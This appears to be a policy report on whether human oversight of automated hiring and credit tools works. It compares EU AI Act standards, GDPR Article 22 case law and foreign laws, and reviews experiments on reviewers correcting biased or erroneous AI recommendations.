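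Measuring reviewers' catch rate precisely requires many test cases. If testers plant 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. To narrow that range to about five points either way, testers need some 370 planted errors. If one output in twenty is wrong, as in real use, reviewers would have to check 7,400 cases, which would take 740 hours. Testers can save time by planting errors more densely, but a recruiter is probably more alert when every second file contains a mistake than when mistakes are rare.

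The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, went further and called for randomised controlled trials in the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. A vendor might randomly assign cases to the tool alone, to recruiters alone or to both together, and compare the results. If oversight could not prevent a system's biases, the system should not go into use in that form. The final Act does not require trials. They would be expensive for a small vendor, but the expense seems reasonable for software that handles hundreds of thousands of applications. Several vendors could also share a test set.

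Any result would hold only for the conditions of the test. The Commission's preference for requirements on the product is a problem here, because d and f also depend on the employer's staff. The instructions for use could partly solve this. A vendor could test the tool with trained recruiters at six minutes per application and write both conditions into the instructions. Since Article 26 obliges the employer to follow the instructions, an employer that allowed only 36 seconds per application would arguably break the law. That would settle the question of workload, which the Act leaves open. However, a vendor has little commercial reason to include these conditions unless the standard requires it.

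Planted errors also have to be clear-cut, such as two swapped scores or a deleted licence, so the test does not cover a recruiter's choice between two decent applicants. It does not show either whether an applicant got a hearing, so a legislature that wants oversight for the sake of dignity will need other rules.

### Should private standards bodies decide this?

A 3% limit on errors would set how many people a system may wrongly reject before it breaks the law. Critics argue that private organisations should not make such decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting rules that affect fundamental rights be written in a closed, industry-dominated process.

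The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the public should also see the committee's minutes and learn whom its experts work for.

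The European Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission does not hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows it only which national body appointed each person. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman noted that the court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants.

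It is therefore hard to check whether industry dominates the committee. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the survey is self-reported, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. The Commission also argues that companies have much of the necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but companies also benefit from a test that is easy to pass, which is a good reason to publish who sits on the committee.

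Groups that represent the public do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all its working groups. But in slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, the trade unions explained that they can vote only through the national bodies and do not have an expert for each of the 34 members. They described their formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The EU gives the confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

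The Commission points out that anyone can comment during the enquiry. The 2025 decision to speed up the process weakens this defence, because comments on a draft that skips the formal vote go into the next version, after vendors have started using the first. Few people seem to comment anyway. BSI, Britain's standards body, invited comments on the oversight draft, and its page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, showed four comments.

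In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and also encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency. This answers the charge that nobody supervises the process, but it leaves open whether the process is suitable for making decisions about rights, which was never really a question of maladministration.

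The European Commission (2025) has conceded that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should avoid interpreting the law, but setting a maximum error rate would interpret the word "effectively". Without a maximum, the vendor and the authority would still be left to argue about what that word means. Workload raises a similar problem. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate working conditions. A minimum of six minutes per application would protect applicants, but it would also regulate how recruiters work.

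It would probably be best for standards bodies to write the test methods and for public authorities to set the numerical limits. Engineers and psychologists know how to plant errors, time a shutdown and calculate a margin of error, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. The Commission could set such limits through "common specifications", technical rules it may adopt under Article 41 of the Act when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

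Even then, designing the test would still involve choices about rights. If the only errors testers plant are swapped scores and missing licences, a recruiter can pass without noticing that the system keeps ranking women with career breaks at the bottom. Groups that represent those applicants therefore need a real say in designing the test, wherever the pass mark comes from.

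## What do other laws require, and whom do they bind?

Job applicants in the EU cannot yet rely on the AI Act's design duties, but the GDPR, a privacy law, has limited automated decisions about them since 2018. Other countries have adopted their own limits. Most of these laws regulate the organisation that makes a decision, not the company that built the software.

### When the score is the decision

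Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out the main conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so a hiring tool that sends out its own rejections is covered.

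An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no applicant complains.

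The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whether to lend.

The CJEU rejected that argument. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody could have given OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

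This makes it riskier for an employer to rely on a recruiter's signature. Suppose 380 of 400 applicants score below 50 and the recruiter rejects 376 of them. A court could well conclude that the score decided those cases, even though the recruiter approved each rejection. However, the court set no percentage in its ruling, and its reasoning depended partly on the fact that the agency knew the scoring method and the bank didn't. An employer that runs the software itself might argue that its case is different for that reason.

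The ruling also moved responsibility from the lender towards the company that produced the score, but not as far as the AI Act does. The GDPR mainly binds "controllers", who determine why and how personal data are processed. SCHUFA was a controller because it collected the data and sold the scores. A vendor that only licenses ranking software to employers may not be a controller, even if it chose every feature of the program.

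### What the applicant can find out

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the court responsible for enforcing that decision did not know what the company had to disclose.

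The CJEU held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A complicated formula would not be enough, since few customers could use it. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. For instance, a rejected job applicant might learn that her score of 41 would have been 63 if she had held a forklift licence.

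If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A company therefore can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method confidential, as SCHUFA had tried to do.

These rights put some indirect pressure on designers. An employer that buys a tool that cannot produce explanations for its scores may be unable to answer an applicant lawfully. This gives the employer a reason to choose another tool, provided it notices the problem before buying.

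### A human check that ruled out a technology

In June 2022, the court went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case about air passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national units, which search them for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Software compares the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as a combination of route and booking method. Staff must then review each match individually, by non-automated means, before other authorities act on it.

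In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the software's matches found that at least five out of every six people it flagged had been matched wrongly.

The court held that the directive does not allow self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention and review. One reason was that the directive requires pre-determined criteria, and criteria that a system keeps rewriting are not pre-determined. The court was also concerned that nobody might know why an opaque program had flagged a passenger. The reviewer would then have nothing to check the match against, and the passenger would struggle to challenge it in court.

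This is the clearest case in which a duty of human review limits how a system may be built. The court considered what the reviewer needs to know and excluded a technology that would not provide that information. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring model that gives no reasons for its outputs, even if the vendor stopped training it before the sale. But the judgment interprets one directive about the mass screening of people who are not suspected of anything, and courts have not extended it to a general ban on opaque models.

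### Taking part and overseeing effectively

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both concern people who work with automated systems. Baum and Laux argue that the test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a human was present in the chain of decision, while the test in Article 14 is whether a human was effective as an overseer.

On that reading, a recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it might keep a decision from counting as "solely" automated without overseeing anything. A different tool might send rejections by itself while two trained people watch the results and stop it when something looks wrong. This arrangement could satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22. Baum and Laux think the supervised tool may protect applicants better than the inattentive recruiter, which is plausible if the two supervisors can step in before the rejections go out.

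Courts have required more than a human presence under Article 22. In a Dutch case, four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. netzpolitik.org reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. Uber had not heard the drivers, and had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

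The AI Act also requires an overseer to have information and authority, among other things. After the SCHUFA and Uber cases, the larger practical difference is probably that courts apply Article 22 of the GDPR to one organisation's past decisions, while Article 14 of the AI Act binds the vendor before its first sale.

### The plan to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for the changes to be clarified. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle that the court had recognised.

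Member states responded to this criticism. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its exceptions but relaxed the test for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A May draft by the Council (2026) explains that an organisation may automate such a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the less intrusive one.

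At present, if a person could do the job equally well, that can count against an organisation's claim that automation is necessary. Under the May wording, the employer that would need 500 hours a month to review 5,000 applications could argue that software may reject people first and that recruiters need only review the cases of those who object. If 2% object, the recruiters would have 100 cases to review, which would take ten hours. The other 4,900 applicants would still have a right to human intervention, but each would have to know about it and use it.

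In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed package to four past workplace disputes. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, as *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports. They also found that employers would have more grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for example that a worker wanted the data as evidence for an employment dispute. These are predictions about how judges would have ruled, and they come from a trade union body, but the conclusion about Uber follows fairly directly from the new wording.

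None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft.

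The same package contains a small step towards binding designers. The GDPR already requires controllers to build data protection into their processing. The Council of the EU's May draft would extend this duty to "processors", companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, and apply it to the services they offer. A vendor that hosts a ranking tool for employers would often be a processor. But the duty concerns data protection in general and would not by itself require a pause control or a way to restore a rejected applicant.

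### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offer safeguards. They must inform the person, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

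The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. A recruiter who reads a whole application and glances at the score is therefore more likely to count as meaningfully involved than one who sees only the score. But the Act sets no minimum time, training or level of authority, and it lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

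The new wording improves on "solely" because it rules out token approval by a human. However, failing the test now has milder consequences. Under the old rule, an employer whose recruiter did nothing useful might have made an unlawful decision, but now it will usually owe the applicant safeguards, which are useful only if the applicant finds out about them. The duties still fall on the organisation that controls the data, which is consistent with the complaint by Parliament's human rights committee that British law leaves responsibility with AI's users.

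### A treaty that mentions dignity

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty requires states to have measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy. They must also ensure adequate transparency and oversight, and accountability for harm to human rights.

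These duties cover the whole "lifecycle" of an AI system, including its design, so the treaty as written applies at an earlier stage than most privacy laws. But it binds states, and each state decides what adequate oversight means. A vendor would have to change its product only if a national law required it to.

The treaty is also stricter about governments than about companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other firms, a state can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", a phrase broad enough to allow weak ones. The treaty does not cover national security activities. A signature alone changes nothing for an applicant, because the treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

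### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the EU's model. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. This category includes AI used to evaluate people for jobs and loans.

Companies that offer high-impact AI must plan how to manage its risks, protect users and explain its results as far as is technically possible. They must also have people manage and supervise the AI, and keep records of what they did. The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to those that build it into their own products and services, so it covers both the maker of a ranking tool and a recruitment website that uses one.

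A company that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is far below the EU's and would hardly matter to a large vendor, but an order to stop selling a product could matter much more.

A separate privacy rule, in force since March 2024, lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it.

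### The United States and Canada

California has the most detailed definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs, housing, loans, education or healthcare. A tool falls outside these regulations only if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews and analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

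Under this test, the recruiter with 36 seconds for each application may know what a score means and may be free to ignore it. But she can hardly analyse the score, the CV and the references in that time, so the employer would probably have to treat the tool as automated. It would then have to notify applicants beforehand and explain on request how it used the tool. It might also have to let them opt out, although the regulations exempt some hiring tools that work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

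California's duties apply mainly to the business that uses the technology. The regulations give existing users until 1 January 2027 to comply. Some vendors have a narrower duty to give their customers the facts they need for a risk assessment, but this duty does not require them to redesign their tools.

Colorado's original 2024 act went further, covering any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. Involving a recruiter did not by itself exempt a hiring tool. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and developers also had to document how people should use and monitor the system. A rejected applicant would have received reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

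In August 2025 legislators postponed that act's start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. Companies had complained about the cost of the original duties, much as they did in the EU. A state acting alone also has less leverage over vendors than the EU, because they can more easily give up one state's customers.

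In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies using AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A system is covered even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test the system before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable oversight. Where appropriate, they must give people harmed by the system access to human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and they must stop using a system that does not comply unless they obtain a waiver. A later administration can withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress.

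Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, also binds only the federal government. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

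Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is one of the few rules that match the amount of human involvement to the stakes. A department could automate a routine permit but not a decision with lasting effects on someone's livelihood. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire that sets the impact level, and saves money if the level is lower. Canada's attempt to regulate private developers, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

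### China

China's privacy law, in force since November 2021, resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law binds whoever handles the personal data.

A second set of rules, in force since March 2022, governs recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose posts for a news feed. Providers must set up mechanisms for manual intervention, so this duty does affect how a service is built. But the same article requires them to promote content that fits "mainstream" values. Requiring human control does not guarantee that it will protect anyone's rights. An employee who can push a post down the feed may be protecting children from harmful content or hiding criticism of the government.

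### How few of these laws reach the designer

The table compares the laws on the points that matter most to an applicant and a vendor.

| Law | What triggers it | Who must comply | What the human must do | What the affected person can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a serious effect | The controller of the data | Intervene on request when contract or consent is the basis | Human intervention, a hearing, an explanation | In force, with changes pending |
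| UK 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The controller of the data | Intervene on request | Information, human intervention, a way to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| Council of Europe treaty | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | States | Provide adequate oversight, as each state defines it | Remedies under national law | Needs five ratifications |
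| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Developers and companies that build AI into services | Manage and supervise the system | An explanation where feasible | In force since January 2026 |
| California's regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Mainly the business using it | Understand, analyse and be able to change the result | Notice, information, sometimes an opt-out | Compliance due by January 2027 |
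| Colorado's 2024 act | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Developers and deployers | Review appeals where feasible | Reasons, correction, an appeal | Postponed, then apparently replaced |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Federal agencies | Oversee the system after training | Human review or appeal where appropriate | Practices due by April 2026 |
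| Canada's directive | A system that makes or assists an administrative decision | Federal departments | Make the final decision at the two higher levels | Reasons and a way to appeal | In effect since 2019 |
| China's privacy law | An automated decision with a major effect | Whoever handles the data | Decide if the person refuses automation | An explanation, refusal | In force since November 2021 |

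Only South Korea's act and Colorado's original act put general duties on developers, and Colorado's duties mostly concerned care and documentation. None of the nine laws contains a list like Article 14's, which includes a power to reverse each output and a way to stop the system. A vendor that sells only in California could comply with nearly all the rules that apply to it and still offer a tool whose only control is an "accept all" button. The employer would then have to find another way to give its recruiters real control.

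Most of these laws grew out of privacy or administrative law, which largely explains whom they bind. Privacy law regulates the use of personal data, so it binds organisations that use such data. Administrative law binds the officials who make decisions. The EU started from product safety law, where the manufacturer has always been the obvious party to regulate.

The legal effect of human involvement also varies by jurisdiction. In Britain and California, a recruiter's meaningful involvement takes a hiring decision outside the special rules on automation. Employers therefore benefit from giving recruiters real work to do, but also from making a superficial check look serious, and applicants rarely have the evidence to tell the difference. Under the EU's AI Act, Canada's directive and the US memorandum, adding a person does not remove the system from the rules, so there is less to gain from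 overstating that person's role.

Rules for public bodies can still influence design through purchasing. A federal agency that must oversee a system needs controls and records to do so, and it can refuse to sign a contract without them. A vendor that builds these features for the government may keep them in the version it sells to everyone else. A company with 30 employees that needs a cheap hiring tool lacks a large agency's bargaining power and usually has to take the product as it is.

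## Does mandated human oversight reduce errors and unfairness?

Most of these laws assume that software will treat people better if a person can overrule it. Researchers have tested that assumption on recruiters, bank staff, doctors and law students. People catch some of the software's mistakes, and in a few settings most of them. But in two hiring experiments, they did not stop a biased tool from discriminating.

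### 1,411 professionals and two versions of a tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a trust game, which stood in for a loan. Each player received 100 units of experimental money, invested it, got 300 back and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do best. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser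 extent, Germans.

Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair tool and 477 with the generic one. The screen showed a grade for each applicant and marked which characteristics had raised or lowered it. The researchers told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also tied each professional's pay to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed.

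The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very much. Even when the grades strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the tool's advice. In practice, the professionals earned no more with AI than without it.

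This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. That preference disappeared when they used the fair tool and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals, who made the final choice, therefore did not correct the generic tool's discrimination or pass on the full benefit of the fair tool, and the warning about discrimination did not prevent this.

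Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also say that people overrode the fair tool to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. Their figures fit this second claim less well, because personal preferences affected choices about equally whether people had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. A simpler reading is that people kept their habits and the tool had a small additional influence on their choices.

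Thirteen of the participants later gave interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions or the AI's had turned out.

The EU's AI Act singles out automation bias for overseers to stay aware of. That awareness would have helped very little in this experiment, because people were already ignoring most of the advice, including the good advice.

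### When people copied the machine

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment, found the opposite tendency. The researchers recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. One candidate was plainly unsuitable, which let the researchers discard careless answers. The other four were about equally good, and two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Each participant therefore had to leave out one good candidate, and the researchers recorded which group got two of the three places.

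Participants favoured neither group when they had balanced AI recommendations or none at all. When the simulated AI recommended only one group for a well-paid job, that group got the majority of places about 90% of the time, whether or not it was the White group. When the researchers tested milder biases based on the behaviour of three real language models, participants favoured White candidates at roughly the same rate as the AI did.

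Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group.

Several differences could explain why the European professionals barely followed the AI and the Americans copied it. The four good CVs in the American study were nearly equal, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and they had little else to base their choice on. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had already told the researchers which of these they valued. The Americans also had a strict time limit and did not know that the study was about bias, because the researchers had said it was about whether AI agrees with people and saves time. Professional experience may matter too, although Americans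 who had hired people before resisted the AI no better than those who had not.

The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which factor mattered most. A recruiter with 400 applications and 36 seconds for each is probably closer to the American participants, since many of the CVs will look alike and the recruiter has no time to tell them apart. In both experiments, the tool's bias affected the final choice.

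### Real recruiters in Denmark

Field evidence is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. When an employer has a vacancy, a recruiter at the portal searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. Since 2023, an AI tool has first offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can use or skip. The study covered 58,765 jobs and about 1.35 million contacts over 27 months.

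They divided the share of women in the database who ended up on a list by the share of men who did. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be on the list, and 0.7 means a woman was 70% as likely as a man.

| How the list came about | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| A recruiter's search without the AI's list | 0.81 |
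| A recruiter's choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.88 |
| Both of a recruiter's steps together | 0.85 |

The recruiters made the AI's list noticeably more balanced, and the balance improved as they looked more closely at candidates. The candidates they contacted were a more balanced group than those whose CVs they only opened. The ratio for recruiters who used the AI also rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters needed time to learn the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

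The recruiters decided when to skip the AI's list, often because of the industry or how hard the job seemed. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore reflect the kind of job rather than the AI's help. Comparing the AI's list with the recruiters' choices from it is more reliable, because both cover the same jobs. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the recruiters raised it to 0.79.

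However, a balanced list is not necessarily a correct one. The ratio compares all the women in the database with all the men, regardless of occupation, and Jobindex has no data on whom employers eventually hired. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender in its search results, a separate safeguard that many employers lack. The study shows that people can reduce a tool's bias when they do a real search of their own, but it does not show how much recruiters would reduce it if they only clicked through a ranking.

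### Mistakes that a document can prove

Unfairness in a single hiring decision is hard to see because someone can usually defend either choice. Other mistakes are easier to catch because the evidence is in the file.

If a person does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, provided the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the attorneys who review the paperwork have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum. In one random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none,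 although six had defects serious enough for rejection. No AI was involved in these decisions, so the errors show how poorly people can check paperwork on their own when they have too little time.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on a large language model. For each legal requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, picks out quotes and tables, confirms that they appear in the file, and then recommends whether the case passes. The user sees the recommendation with the quotes attached and can open the original page.

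To test the assistant, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to review 12 cases each, with or without it. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which a creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, while students without the assistant caught 11. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

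The students made fewer mistakes with the software than without it, and the biggest improvements came where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date or an amount. However, they had more than twice as much time per case as the court's staff, and a checklist that the court does not normally use. Few of the cases had serious defects, so some of the gains are based on only a few files.

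Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, suggests that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. But it also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

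*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they sent. This shows some engagement, but a doctor can rewrite a draft's greeting and still miss a wrong dose.

A second AI would be a cheaper checker than a person, but it can also miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of having a language model compare a medical note with the transcript of the appointment. When the researchers had added or altered something in a note, the model scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When they had removed something, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the software first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note,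 but the more sensitive of the two methods that did this still found only about 37% of the notes with an omission.

### What the older reviews concluded

Much of the pessimism about human oversight goes back to Green (2022), a review of 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Many of the policies relied on human oversight, but Green found little evidence that people could do what was expected of them. Vaccaro et al. (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

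The European hiring experiment fits this average, since professionals with an accurate tool would have earned more by deferring to it. The default-judgment study is an exception. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so the earlier pattern suggests that students using it would score lower than the assistant alone. Instead, they scored slightly higher on six of the seven, although this difference was not statistically significant.

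The nature of the task probably explains much of this. A student can confirm a quoted date in seconds, but would need several minutes to find it in a file of about 55 pages. A recruiter who sees a score of 41 has no comparable fact to check. Oversight seems most likely to work where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A legislature that requires oversight for every high-risk system includes many tasks where checking is not much easier.

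### Four things an overseer needs

The failures have different causes and need different remedies. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers can reduce risks only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the overseer can change what happens. A stop button that does nothing does not count, nor does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Participants in both hiring experiments could choose any applicant, so a lack of power cannot explain why the tools' bias affected their choices. Power may affect the other conditions, though. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, people who had no meaningful choice also felt they knew less about the situation.

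Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and decide what to do about it. The Americans did not know that the AI was biased and had little chance to find out in four rounds of CVs. Earlier studies cited by Worledge and colleagues found that free-text explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence that people can check themselves seems to help. The European tool showed how much each characteristic counted, so professionals could see why an applicant had a low grade but not whether the grade was right.

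Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind will wander. Better software can make inattention worse. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". Workload also matters. Green says overseers often have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

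Overseers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the override to push applicants of colour down the list. More often, an overseer has two jobs that conflict. Sterz and colleagues imagine a manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates, and who therefore hesitates to invite someone the tool has ranked low. Some recruiters will also stop overriding scores if they must write a report each time they override one but not when they accept one.

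The design duties in the AI Act mainly address overseers' power and knowledge, which a vendor can support with buttons and displays. Overseers' attention and intentions depend much more on the employer. The Act requires the employer to give overseers training, authority and support, but not to make them independent of the managers who want the vacancy filled. The interviews with the European professionals suggest that this is a serious gap.

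### Which remedies have evidence behind them

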